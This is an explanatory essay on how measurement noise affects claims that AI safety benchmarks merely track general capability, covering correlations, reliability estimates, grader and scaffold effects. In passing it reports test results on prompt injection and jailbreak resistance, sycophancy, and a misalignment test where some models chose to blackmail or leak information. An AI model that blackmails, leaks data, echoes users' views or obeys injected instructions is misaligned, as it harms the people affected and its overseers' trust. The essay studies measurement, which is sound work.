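# Measurement error in claims that AI safety benchmarks merely track capability

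## The claim that safety benchmarks only track capability

An AI safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring a model's responses. Its makers intend the score to measure a property related to harm, such as the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests or to treat people alike regardless of race. Capability benchmarks have the same form but test skills such as mathematics or reading. AI developers publish both kinds of score when they release a model.

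Models that score higher on capability benchmarks often score higher on safety benchmarks too. Some researchers therefore argue that many safety benchmarks measure little beyond general capability, so a better safety score may only mean a more capable model. Ren, Basart and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, gave the argument its present form in *Safetywashing* (2024). They compared chat models' scores on dozens of safety evaluations with the models' general capability, using up to 26 models, and found that around half of the evaluations tracked capability closely. "Safetywashing" is their term for misrepresenting capability gains as safety progress.

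Safety and capability scores both contain noise, which distorts correlations between them. The strength of the argument therefore depends partly on how much noise there is and which scores it affects.

### Scores, correlations and noise

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 of them (79%) rely wholly or mainly on the percentage of items with a given yes-or-no outcome, such as "harmful" or "harmless". Benchmark makers typically report that percentage without a confidence interval, so readers cannot tell how much it might change if someone reran the test.

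To compare two benchmarks, researchers need a model panel, which is a set of models tested on both. The scores must also vary from model to model. Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. If every model scores nearly 100% on a benchmark, the scores have almost no variance, and readers can learn very little from the benchmark's correlations.

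The Pearson correlation expresses how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

r = covariance of the two scores ÷ (standard deviation of the first × standard deviation of the second)

The covariance of two benchmarks is the average, across models, of the product of each model's deviations from the two mean scores. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations gives the Pearson correlation, which ranges from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. The Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it measures only how closely the two benchmarks agree on the order of the models.

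Scores for five models in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) illustrate how noise can affect a rank correlation. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini score 33.3, 46.7, 53.6, 59.1 and 77.2 percent. On R-Judge, a safety benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and judges whether each is safe or unsafe, their balanced accuracies (the average of accuracy on safe and on unsafe records) are 0.51, 0.55, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.76. The Pearson correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.74, and the Spearman correlation, which uses only the ranks, is 0.70. GPT-4o and o3-mini are only 0.01 apart on R-Judge. If their R-Judge scores were swapped, the Pearson correlation would rise only to 0.77, but the Spearman correlation would rise to 0.90. Five models are far too few to support any conclusion,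 and a single swap matters much less in a larger panel, but ranking scores does not remove the noise in them.

Test theory, the branch of psychology that deals with such noise, starts from a simple model:

observed score = true score + error

A model's true score is the average it would get over all repetitions of the measurement, and measurement error is the difference between an observed score and the true score. If errors are unrelated to true scores, the variance of observed scores is the sum of the true-score variance and the error variance. Reliability is the share of observed variance that comes from true scores. If observed scores across a panel of models have a variance of 100 and errors account for 20 of it, the reliability is 0.8. Reliability depends on the panel as well as the benchmark, because the same amount of error makes up a larger share of the variance when the models are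 nearly equal. Researchers estimate reliability from repeated runs or from the agreement between parts of a test.

A true score may not measure the property people care about. A benchmark that counted every answer containing "I'm sorry" as a refusal might be highly reliable, giving nearly identical results each time, but it would count a model as refusing even when it apologised and then complied.

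Independent errors in two scores move the observed correlation towards zero. Statisticians can estimate and correct this effect if they know the reliability of both scores.

### How Ren and colleagues compute a capability correlation

Ren and colleagues begin with a table of scores, with one row per model and one column for each of 12 capability benchmarks. These include MMLU (exam questions in many academic subjects), MedQA (medical exam questions), MATH and GSM8K (mathematics), and several tests of common sense and reading. They standardise each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that a benchmark with widely spread scores does not outweigh the others.

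Next they extract the first principal component. This is the set of 12 weights, with squares that add up to one, for which the weighted sum of a model's scores varies most across the panel. According to the appendix, they compute it using a matrix of Spearman correlations. The weighted sum is the model's capability score. Among the chat models it ranges from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, and the component accounts for 70.8% of the variance in the table. A separate run on 27 base models, which have had no training as chat assistants, gives 78.3%. The other 29.2% for chat models is a mixture of specific skills and noise, which the method does not separate. The 12 benchmarks also contribute unequally, with MedQA correlating with the capability score at 0.897 and MATH at only 0.615.

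In the last step, they orient each safety benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model, then compute its capability correlation, which is the Spearman correlation between its scores and the capability scores. As a check, they repeat the calculation with estimated training compute in place of the capability score, for the 21 chat models with usable estimates. The results for the highly correlated benchmarks barely change. For ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, the correlation is 81.6% with compute and 82.2% with capability.

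The results describe a panel of open-weight models from 2024 and earlier, mainly from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Falcon and Gemma families.

### A wide spread of results

The table gives some of the capability correlations that Ren and colleagues report. They write them as percentages, so 82.2% means a correlation of 0.822.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Chat models | Base models |
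|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Judges everyday moral situations correctly | 82.2% | 70.3% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 69.7% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers over several turns, as graded by a language model | 78.7% | 64.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Decides alike for different demographic groups | 33.2% | 14.1% |
| GCG jailbreaks | Resists computer-generated attack strings | −28.4% | −61.5% |
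| Human jailbreaks | Resists attack prompts written by people | −31.4% | −79.2% |
| TAP jailbreaks | Resists attacks that another model writes | −42.8% | −78.7% |
| Sycophancy | Does not echo the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −65.6% |

These percentages are correlations, which have to be squared to give shares of variance. The correlation for ETHICS is 0.822, and its square is 0.68, so capability accounts for about two thirds of the variance in the models' ranks on that benchmark. In the abstract for the NeurIPS conference proceedings, Ren and colleagues write that the capability component largely explains the variance on many safety benchmarks. If "largely" means more than half, the correlation has to exceed 0.71. For chat models, the top three rows exceed that threshold. Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built from users' votes between pairs of anonymous models, falls below it at 62.1%.

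Ren and colleagues describe sycophancy as having a low correlation with capability in one place and a significant negative one in another. The second description is better, because at a correlation of −0.668, capability predicts a model's rank on the sycophancy test about as well as it would at +0.668, but in the opposite direction. Scaling a model up makes its score on such a benchmark worse, so the benchmark is no use for safetywashing, but it is still not independent of capability.

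The columns for base and chat models also differ more than one would expect from the paper's general remark that using base models does not markedly change the analysis. Jailbreak resistance has a weak or moderate negative correlation among chat models and a strong one among base models. On the ambiguous questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, the correlation is +30.8% for base models and −37.3% for chat models.

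The finding that "around half" of safety benchmarks track capability also depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues include GPQA (77.7%) and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages (88.8%), because researchers had used both to study how people might supervise AI systems more able than themselves. But GPQA is a science exam, so its correlation with general ability is unsurprising, and Wang and colleagues use it as a measure of capability. The results for ETHICS and TruthfulQA matter more, because their makers set out to measure something other than capability. The result for AdvGLUE, which adds typos, paraphrases and other adversarial changes to ordinary language tasks, also matters more. Its capability correlation is 65.5%, against 61.7% for the same tasks without the changes, so the changes did not make the test less correlated with capability.

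The ETHICS figures in the appendix hint at noise. Among chat models, the five subtests' correlations with capability range from 38.8% (deontology) to 75.0% (utilitarianism), but the whole test's correlation is 82.2%, higher than any subtest's. The base models show the same pattern. Adding up subtests averages out noise, which would produce this pattern. It also averages out whatever is peculiar to each subtest, and we can't tell from the correlations alone which effect is responsible.

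### When the formula builds capability in

For one pair of metrics the cause of the high correlation is plain algebra. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability. Two common metrics for this are the Brier score and the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. In its simplest form the Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where c is the model's confidence in its answer and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Ren and colleagues split it into two terms:

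Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Here p is the share of answers with confidence c that are right. The first term is the squared calibration error, and its square root is the RMS calibration error. The second is the refinement term, which, above 50% accuracy, shrinks as the model gets more answers right. It does not measure whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

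A model that always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0.24, the sum of a calibration term of 0 and a refinement term of 0.6 × 0.4. A second model always reports 100% confidence and is right 95% of the time. It is overconfident, but its Brier score is far better at 0.05, the sum of a calibration term of 0.0025 and a refinement term of 0.0475. Across a panel of models with very different accuracies, the refinement term far outweighs the calibration term.

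Among chat models, MMLU accuracy has a 95.5% correlation with the Brier score on MMLU and a 20.1% correlation with the RMS calibration error, with both metrics reversed so that higher is better. For these metrics, Ren and colleagues use accuracy on the same questions rather than the capability score. Measurement noise doesn't cast doubt on the first figure, because the Brier score's formula guarantees a close link with accuracy. No such guarantee supports the second figure. It may be low because calibration is a separate property, or because 26 models' calibration errors are hard to estimate precisely. The correlation is also not low on every benchmark, since it reaches 47.9% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

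R-Judge's correlation with capability also depends on the metric in newer models. Wang and colleagues scored the same verdicts from 20 models released in 2024 and 2025 in two ways. The Spearman correlation with MMLU was +0.76 under F1, R-Judge's official metric, which rewards catching unsafe records. It was +0.16 under specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly calls safe. Anyone claiming that R-Judge tracks capability therefore has to specify the metric.

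### What counts as a high correlation

Ren and colleagues give three reference points for interpreting their results. They treat a correlation below 40% as low. The 12 capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points, so a safety benchmark at that level looks much like another capability benchmark. The mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams meant to measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%.

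"Safetywashing" recommends that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark report its capability correlation, that designers look for safety properties decorrelated from capability, and that developers claim progress on safety only where it has improved relative to capability. The paper argues that warnings about proper use are not enough, and gives BBQ as an example. BBQ includes a set of questions in which the passage states the answer, meant to test reading comprehension as a contrast to the ambiguous questions. That set has a capability correlation of 76.8%, but Google DeepMind has still reported it as a safety result.

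Treating a benchmark as a measure of safety when it in fact measures capability is an example of what psychologists call the jangle fallacy, the belief that two things differ because they have different names. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) described a procedure for catching this error that requires two kinds of evidence. Convergent validity means that different ways of measuring the same property agree. Discriminant validity means that a test does not correlate too highly with tests of other properties.

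Their classic case is a test of social intelligence from George Washington University. Three of its subtests correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, and at 0.29 to 0.48 with subtests of general mental alertness. Because the social subtests correlated at least as strongly with intelligence tests as with one another, the data did not support treating social intelligence as a separate dimension. Yet six of the nine cross-correlations fall below 0.40, so a fixed cutoff of 40% would have classified them as low.

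A fixed cutoff doesn't work here because the size of a correlation depends on how noisy the tests are. Campbell and Fiske said that correlations must be judged in light of the reliabilities of the measures involved. *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity* (Rönkkö and Cho, 2022) defines two measures as having discriminant validity if the absolute value of their correlation, after correction for measurement error, is low enough to regard them as measuring different things. Researchers in psychology don't always make this correction either. In three journals of organisational research from 2013 to 2016, Rönkkö and Cho counted 18 studies that relied on raw correlations between scores and two that corrected them for unreliability, though many others used statistical models that allow for error.

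The capability correlations in *Safetywashing* are all raw, as are the three correlations used as yardsticks. Neither the main text nor the appendix reports any benchmark's reliability or corrects any figure for noise. Two safety benchmarks with the same underlying relation to capability could therefore fall on opposite sides of the 40% line because one has fewer items or a less consistent grader.

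### Two inferences from one number

People draw two different conclusions from capability correlations, and noise affects them differently.

One argument is that a safety benchmark is redundant if it correlates highly with capability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about some tests, using 56 benchmarks and 53 models, a wider base than the 2024 study had. On average, tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other tests of the same safety concept, although for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability was strongly negative. The average correlation of BBQ's accuracy score with reasoning tests was 0.15 higher than with other bias tests (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Independent noise weakens correlations, so it cannot have created this link,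 and the true correlation may well be stronger than the measured one. But even with ETHICS, which has an 82.2% correlation with capability, about a third of the variance in ranks is not predictable from the capability score. The correlation alone does not show whether that third is noise, in which case the benchmark adds nothing, or whether most of it repeats from run to run, in which case the benchmark registers a difference between models that the capability score misses.

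The other conclusion, that a benchmark with a low capability correlation measures something distinct from capability, is the weaker of the two. A benchmark that graded models by coin toss would have a capability correlation near zero, and so would do very well if decorrelation were the only test. A designer could also lower a benchmark's correlation by cutting the number of items. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation is not necessarily informative about a benchmark's quality. In their methods section, however, they read it as a sign that the benchmark measures attributes distinct from general capability, although random error can also produce it. Desai and colleagues, by contrast, decline to treat weak correlations among safety benchmarks as evidence of poor construction, because many safety concepts may have several dimensions.

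*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents resort to dangerous tools, reports a Pearson correlation of about 0.10 between safety and general capability and concludes, with little hedging, that the two are largely decoupled. It measures capability by Chatbot Arena rating, which Ren and colleagues had classed as an alignment benchmark. Only extreme noise could shrink a strong correlation to 0.10, so the conclusion that safety does not simply improve with capability is probably sound for those models. Without a reliability estimate for each score, it is harder to tell whether the relationship is absent or modest. The safety scores come from three runs per model, which is enough for a first estimate of their reliability.

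## Where the noise comes from and how reliability is estimated

*PropensityBench* runs each model three times, which shows how much a score varies when the same test is repeated with the same grader, but not how much it would vary with other scenarios or another grader. Every reliability estimate relies on some repetition of this kind. Only variation from what changes between repetitions counts as error, and the effects of whatever stays fixed become part of the true score.

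A benchmark score has at least six sources of error:

| Source | How it affects a score | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The benchmark holds a few hundred of the many questions its makers could have written | Other items, or two halves of the same set |
| Decoding | A model chooses words partly at random, so one prompt can bring a refusal today and compliance tomorrow | The same prompts again, with new random seeds |
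| Prompt wording | A model may refuse a request in one phrasing and grant it in another | Paraphrases of each prompt |
| Grader | The person or language model that scores responses makes mistakes, and graders differ in strictness | Other graders, and other wordings of the grading instructions |
| Scaffold | The software around an AI agent, which may split up tasks or call tools, changes what the model sees | The same items in several scaffolds |
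| Unparseable answers | The scoring program finds no answer in the response and must count it as safe, unsafe or missing | The same responses, rescored under each rule |

Some of this error does not affect a benchmark's correlation with capability. If a strict grader takes five points off every model's score, each model's distance from the mean stays the same, and so does the correlation. Only errors that differ from model to model lower reliability in the sense used here. A ten-point shift in average scores therefore does not by itself show that a benchmark is unreliable.

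### Standard errors

Wang and colleagues, whose R-Judge results appeared above, published two kinds of reliability evidence for the same tests. In their audit, they examined whether a developer choosing a model for an agent can use one safety benchmark in place of another, so they had to know whether disagreements between rankings were just noise.

The study tested up to 22 models from nine developers, all released in 2024 and 2025, and ran each model once per benchmark. In R-Judge, a model assesses 571 records of other agents' work. In the other three safety benchmarks, the model acts as the agent. InjecAgent (300 items) and AgentDojo (100 items) test whether it obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in the data its tools return, and AgentHarm (44 tasks) tests whether it carries out harmful multi-step tasks. The study measured capability by running MMLU (500 questions) and GPQA (198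 questions) under one protocol instead of using developers' reported figures.

They also gave the models three outside tests: a set of 40 customer-service tasks, a jailbreak test of 50 forbidden requests in three attack templates, and a misalignment test in which a model makes 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak information. Coverage is uneven, and AgentDojo has results for only five models. Wang and colleagues later ran the capability, misalignment and jailbreak tests on about 40 models.

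The cheapest reliability estimate needs only one run. If a model gets a share p of n items right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). On 500 MMLU questions that is at most 2.2 percentage points. Comparing the standard errors with the spread of the models gives:

reliability ≈ 1 − (mean squared standard error ÷ variance of the observed scores)

The median standard error on MMLU is 1.6 points and the standard deviation across models is 8.7, so the reliability is about 1 − 1.6²/8.7², or 0.97. GPQA has fewer questions and a standard error twice as large, at 3.3 points. But the standard deviation across models is also about twice as large, at 18.2, so the reliability is again about 0.97.

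The formula treats the items as independent draws from one large pool. Its error estimate combines variation from the choice of items with randomness in decoding. It leaves out anything that affects all of a model's answers together, such as the wording of the instructions, the grader or the scaffold. It also underestimates the error when items come in clusters, because fifty variants of one scenario carry less information than fifty different scenarios.

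### Split halves

A second method divides the items into two halves, scores every model on each half and correlates the two sets of scores across the panel. Each half has only half the items and so is noisier than the whole test. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

reliability of the whole test = 2r ÷ (1 + r)

Here r is the correlation between the halves. For a test k times as long as the part that gave r, the formula becomes kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r).

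Wang and colleagues averaged r over 50 random splits for every test except the misalignment test, which they split by scenario. The table's last column applies the standard-error formula to their median error, where they report one.

| Test | Models | Items | Correlation of halves | Reliability (Spearman–Brown) | Reliability (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge, specificity | 21 | 570 | 0.98 | 0.99 | – |
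| R-Judge, F1 | 21 | 570 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| InjecAgent | 22 | 300 | 0.95 | 0.98 | – |
| AgentHarm | 19 | 44 | 0.93 | 0.96 | – |
| Jailbreak test | 42 | 20 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| MMLU | 46 | 356 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| GPQA | 45 | 164 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Misalignment test | 22 | 2 scenarios | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.98 |

The item counts include only items with a usable result for every model, which is why MMLU has 356 items here rather than 500. The two reliability columns come from somewhat different panels, so small gaps between them mean little.

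Every test except the misalignment test has a reliability of at least 0.96. AgentHarm reaches this with only 44 tasks because the models' scores on it range widely, from 0.24 to 0.89. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice of items is unlikely to explain why the safety benchmarks rank models differently, and the figures support this conclusion.

The figures don't rule out other errors, because both halves come from a single run with one grader. If the grader were lenient towards one model's style, that model would gain on both halves, and the split-half method would count the gain as true score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates omit variation between runs and between the providers that host the models.

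Reliability also depends on the score, so two scores computed from the same data can differ in reliability. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measures how well 33 models' confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. The overall score correlates at 0.868 between halves of the items, while a contrast between subject areas, computed from the same answers, has a median correlation of 0.249. After the Spearman–Brown correction for using half the items, these become 0.93 and 0.40. Subtracting one score from another removes much of the true-score variance they share, while their separate error variances add. Subtracting capability from a safety score can cause the same problem.

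### Cronbach's alpha

Split-half results depend on how someone splits the test. Cronbach's alpha avoids the choice by using all K items at once:

α = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total scores)

If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If models that do well on one item tend to do well on others, the totals vary more and alpha rises. For items scored yes or no, the same formula is called KR-20.

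Alpha can be high even if the items are barely related. When all K items have equal variance and their average correlation is r̄, alpha equals Kr̄ ÷ (1 + (K − 1)r̄). With an average correlation of 0.098, ten items have an alpha of 0.52, but a hundred have an alpha of 0.92. A high alpha on a long benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the benchmark measures a single property.

Alpha also does not isolate the grader's mistakes. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) demonstrated this with 210 short science answers, each written to contain some of the ten claims on a checklist and omit the others, so the correct verdicts were known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which claims each answer contained. The answers correspond to the models in a panel, and the claims to the items. On the 180 answers with readable verdicts, the judge was wrong 4.72% of the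 time, yet alpha was almost the same for its verdicts (0.5223) as for the correct ones (0.5231).

Independent mistakes at the same rate would have lowered alpha to about 0.470, but this judge's mistakes tended to cluster in the same answers, where they looked like real differences between answers and pushed alpha back up. The near-perfect match is partly a coincidence, as Zhu points out, and 13 questions are too few to rule out a difference of 0.05. The same mechanism applies to benchmarks, where a grader that consistently favours one model makes the benchmark look more reliable.

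### One test, two reliabilities

The two columns of the table give very different reliabilities for the misalignment test. Each model makes 100 decisions, so its score has a standard error of about 4 points. The standard deviation across models is 26 points, which gives a reliability of 1 − 4²/26², or 0.98. But when Wang and colleagues put the blackmail decisions in one half and the leaking decisions in the other, the halves correlated at only 0.54, which the Spearman–Brown formula raises to 0.70.

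The difference in panels can't explain this. The standard deviation of 26 comes from the larger panel, but an error of 4 points is also small compared with the range in the original panel, where the share of harmful decisions ran from 1% for o3-mini to 85% for Mistral-Large.

A reliability of 0.70 means that 30% of the variance in scores does not carry over between scenarios. Sampling noise makes up only about 2 of those 30 percentage points. Most of the rest must come from models that behave differently in the two scenarios, for instance by blackmailing often but leaking rarely. These differences count as true score in the first estimate, because rerunning the same 100 decisions would reproduce them, but as error in the second, because a new scenario might not.

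Both figures can be right, because they apply to different claims. The 0.98 figure is for claims about how these models act in these two scenarios. People who cite a misalignment score usually mean something like the models' tendency to harm people when they have the chance, and 0.70 is the better figure for that.

The lower figure is a rough estimate. With 22 models, the usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.54 runs from about 0.15 to 0.78, which corresponds to a reliability between 0.27 and 0.88. Two scenarios are also too few to show whether either is typical.

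Random splits would have hidden the problem, since each half would have contained decisions from both scenarios. The other safety benchmarks in the table were split randomly. AgentHarm's tasks fall into eight categories of harm, and InjecAgent mixes attacks that do direct damage with attacks that steal data. Splitting them by category might lower their reliabilities too, though probably by less, because they cover more varied situations.

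### Repeated runs

Retest reliability is the correlation, across models, between scores from two separate runs. In human testing, people remember questions or have a bad day, so a retest picks up many kinds of error. A language model that starts each conversation afresh carries nothing over from the first run, so a retest with fixed prompts reveals little besides the randomness of decoding. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) makes this point about a personality questionnaire for models. The questionnaire's scales correlate at 0.965 or higher between runs, and their alphas range from 0.930 to 0.974. As the title indicates, the models' self-descriptions don't match their behavior, even though they are highly repeatable.

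The halves in a split-half calculation can also be sets of runs. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measures how much irrelevant text in a prompt changes a model's accuracy on each question, using 20 trials with the text and 20 without. It then splits the trials randomly and correlates the two halves across questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the correlations for eight models average 0.73 and range from 0.60 to 0.87. On HLE, a test of very difficult questions, the average is 0.50.

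*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) reports the most direct check on how decoding affects safety results. It gave each of 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of words is, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely word. A language model labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

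For Llama 3.1 8B, the label from a single run matched the majority label of the five seeds for 98.7% of requests at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Both figures are slightly inflated because the single run is one of the five that make up the majority.

A single run measures a model's overall score much more reliably than its response to any one request, so Larsen's conclusion that single runs are not enough for a reliable assessment of safety applies mainly to individual requests. If about 10% of labels depart from the majority and the requests vary independently, random decoding adds a standard error of at most about 1 percentage point to a refusal rate over 876 requests. The four models' refusal rates were 78.5%, 79.3%, 81.3% and 92.5%. That error could easily swap the two lowest, but it would not move the highest from first place. On a benchmark with 44 items, the same instability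 could add a standard error of nearly 5 points.

Part of the instability came from the grader. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical text under all five seeds for 154 requests, but Claude 3.5 Haiku, the grader in this comparison, still labelled 9 of those sets inconsistently. It did so for only 1 of Llama's 643 identical sets. Rerunning the model and the grader together combines both kinds of error in one figure.

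A retest can also fail without warning. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, asked graders to score the same responses several times and at first found that 99.8% of the repeats were word-for-word identical. The service relaying the requests had stored the first answers and was returning them. These repeats would have made the graders look almost perfectly consistent.

### Generalizability theory and the grader's ceiling

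The methods described so far combine all sources of variation into a single error term. Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, separates them. A researcher varies several conditions at once, such as items, graders and runs, and estimates the variance components, which are the amounts of variance each condition contributes alone and in combination with others. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), for example, uses this approach to study human and machine graders of a Chinese-language exam.

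In Anand's version, several graders score every model's response to every item:

reliability = V(model) ÷ [V(model) + V(model × item)/I + V(model × grader)/G + V(model × item × grader)/(I × G) + V(residual)/(I × G × R)]

V stands for a variance component, and I, G and R are the numbers of items, graders and runs. The component V(model × grader) is large if graders disagree about which models are better. Item difficulty and grader strictness do not appear in the formula because they affect every model alike. Once researchers have the components, they can do a decision study, in which they put other values of I, G and R into the formula to predict the reliability of a test nobody has run.

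With a single grader, G is 1. As the number of items grows, every error term shrinks towards zero except V(model × grader), so reliability can never exceed

V(model) ÷ [V(model) + V(model × grader)]

More items make the score more precise, but they only make it a more precise record of that one grader's preferences.

Anand estimated this ceiling from about 350,000 gradings. For the public benchmarks, the design covered 42 systems (14 models with three prompt set-ups each), nine graders and three repeats. On questions from MT-Bench, which also appears in Ren and colleagues' study, the ceiling was 0.600, which means that the model-by-grader component is two thirds as large as the model component. Adding a second grader halves that component's effect and raises the ceiling to 0.75. The nine graders included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one. With only the six current graders, the ceiling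 rose to 0.798, with a 95% interval of 0.68 to 0.87, and on two other public benchmarks it was 0.829 and 0.918.

The ceiling also depends on the grading task. The figures above come from a generic scale of 0 to 5. On matched MT-Bench material with eight graders, using the benchmark's own instructions and reference answers raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798. When graders only had to choose the better of two responses, the ceiling rose to 0.986, though on just 11 systems. This method also introduced a new error, because a response won 8.6 percentage points more often when the grader saw it first.

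These benchmarks test helpfulness, and judging whether a model blackmailed someone may be easier than scoring the quality of an essay. Wang and colleagues regraded their misalignment and jailbreak tests with a different model, and the new scores correlated with the old at 0.97 and 0.98. For AgentHarm, agreement between the official score and a refusal rate graded by Gemini was only 0.69. Some of that gap may come from different definitions, because the official score also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

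Rewording the grader's instructions can change scores as much as replacing the grader. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one grader 12 versions of its instructions and had it score six models. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the versions. The average range for the six models was 13.4 percentage points, and changes in surface phrasing alone produced an average range of 10.8 points. DeepSeek V3's range was nearly twice the average, so the rewording did not shift all the models' scores equally.

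Running the same grader twice reveals almost none of the noise that comes from using different graders. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to grade emotional-support conversations. Its measure of noise was 0.095 between two runs of one grader and 1.439 between different graders, about 15 times as large.

Generalizability studies of capability benchmarks find other kinds of model-specific variance. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and attributes about 9% of the variance in scores to the contributor who submitted the model, more than it attributes to the model's architecture. Not all of this variance is error, because contributors differ in how they train models as well as in how they document and submit them.

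### Scaffolds and prompt formats

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) applied the theory to the software around a model, called a scaffold. Six models answered items from four benchmarks directly and through three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored responses. The benchmarks were BBQ, TruthfulQA, a sycophancy test and a test of whether models refuse the right requests. One scaffold let the model reason in steps and call simple tools, and another had a second copy of the model criticise the first draft. Each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. The third, map-reduce, split each question into parts, sent the parts to separate calls and combined the results, which lowered the average by 7.3 points.

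The average effect matters less for reliability than how much the effect differs between models. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. On TruthfulQA, the loss ranged from 1 to 38 points across models. One reason is that map-reduce usually dropped the list of answer options when it split up a question, so the separate calls answered an open question instead of a multiple-choice one.

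Gringras then averaged each model's results over all the benchmarks and scaffolds and estimated the reliability of that composite. The generalizability coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The analysis used only five models, because one of the six lacked valid sycophancy data. The estimated variance between models was about 0.00069, which means their true composite scores had a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points. The coefficient implies that the error in the composite had a standard deviation of about 4.5 points.

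The study treats different benchmarks as repeated measurements of the same thing, so its figure of 0.251 shouldn't be used as the reliability of BBQ or any other single benchmark. If a model does well on bias and badly on sycophancy, the study counts the difference as error. This model-by-benchmark component was by far the largest, at 58.8% of the variance. Anyone who regards bias and sycophancy as separate properties would count most of it as signal.

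The coefficient is relevant to claims about a model's "overall safety", but the estimate is too unstable to be very informative. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy test and falls to 0 when no data are excluded. A decision study predicts a coefficient of 0.51 for a composite of 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds.

A narrower design varies only how a question is asked. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes that might matter to them, such as shutdown or the loss of memory between conversations. Each model answered every question five times in each of five prompt formats. The main analysis excluded three models that gave too few usable answers. Prompt format accounted for 87.6% of the variance that distinguished the remaining five models, and the other 12.4% held across formats.

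Hung found a reliability coefficient of 0.348 for a model's ranking of the outcomes when averaged over all five formats. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the coefficient for a single format would be about 0.10, and reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats. Hung's questions were about preferences, on which a model may have no settled answer, so safety benchmarks probably depend less on format. But repeating the questions five times in one format would not have revealed this dependence.

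Smaller changes in wording also matter. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested five models on reworded harmful requests in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. Between 5% and 13% of the requests that a model handled safely in their standard form drew an unsafe response in at least one other form. Repeating the standard form five times at temperature 0 produced no new unsafe responses in 370 cases. This comparison is biased towards finding an effect of wording, because temperature 0 removes most of the randomness that repeats could reveal, and trying more forms makes it more likely that at least one fails. The gap was largest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that wording affects some models more than others.

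### Answers the scoring program cannot read

Rerunning a benchmark doesn't reduce the error from unparseable answers if a model makes the same formatting mistake every time. The error also appears in both halves of a test, so retest and split-half estimates include it in the true score. Researchers can find it only by reading the responses or scoring them under different rules.

In Wang and colleagues' study, the share of valid responses on InjecAgent ranged from 38.7% to 100% across models. Llama 3.1 8B gave 116 valid responses out of 300 and resisted the attack in 31.9% of them. Its score falls to 12.3% if invalid responses count as successful attacks and rises to 73.7% if they count as safe. o3-mini scores 87.3% under any of these rules because all its responses were valid. InjecAgent's reliability of 0.98 does not reflect this sensitivity to the scoring rule. More capable models tended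 to give more valid responses, with a correlation of 0.55, so the scoring rule can affect how closely the benchmark appears to track capability.

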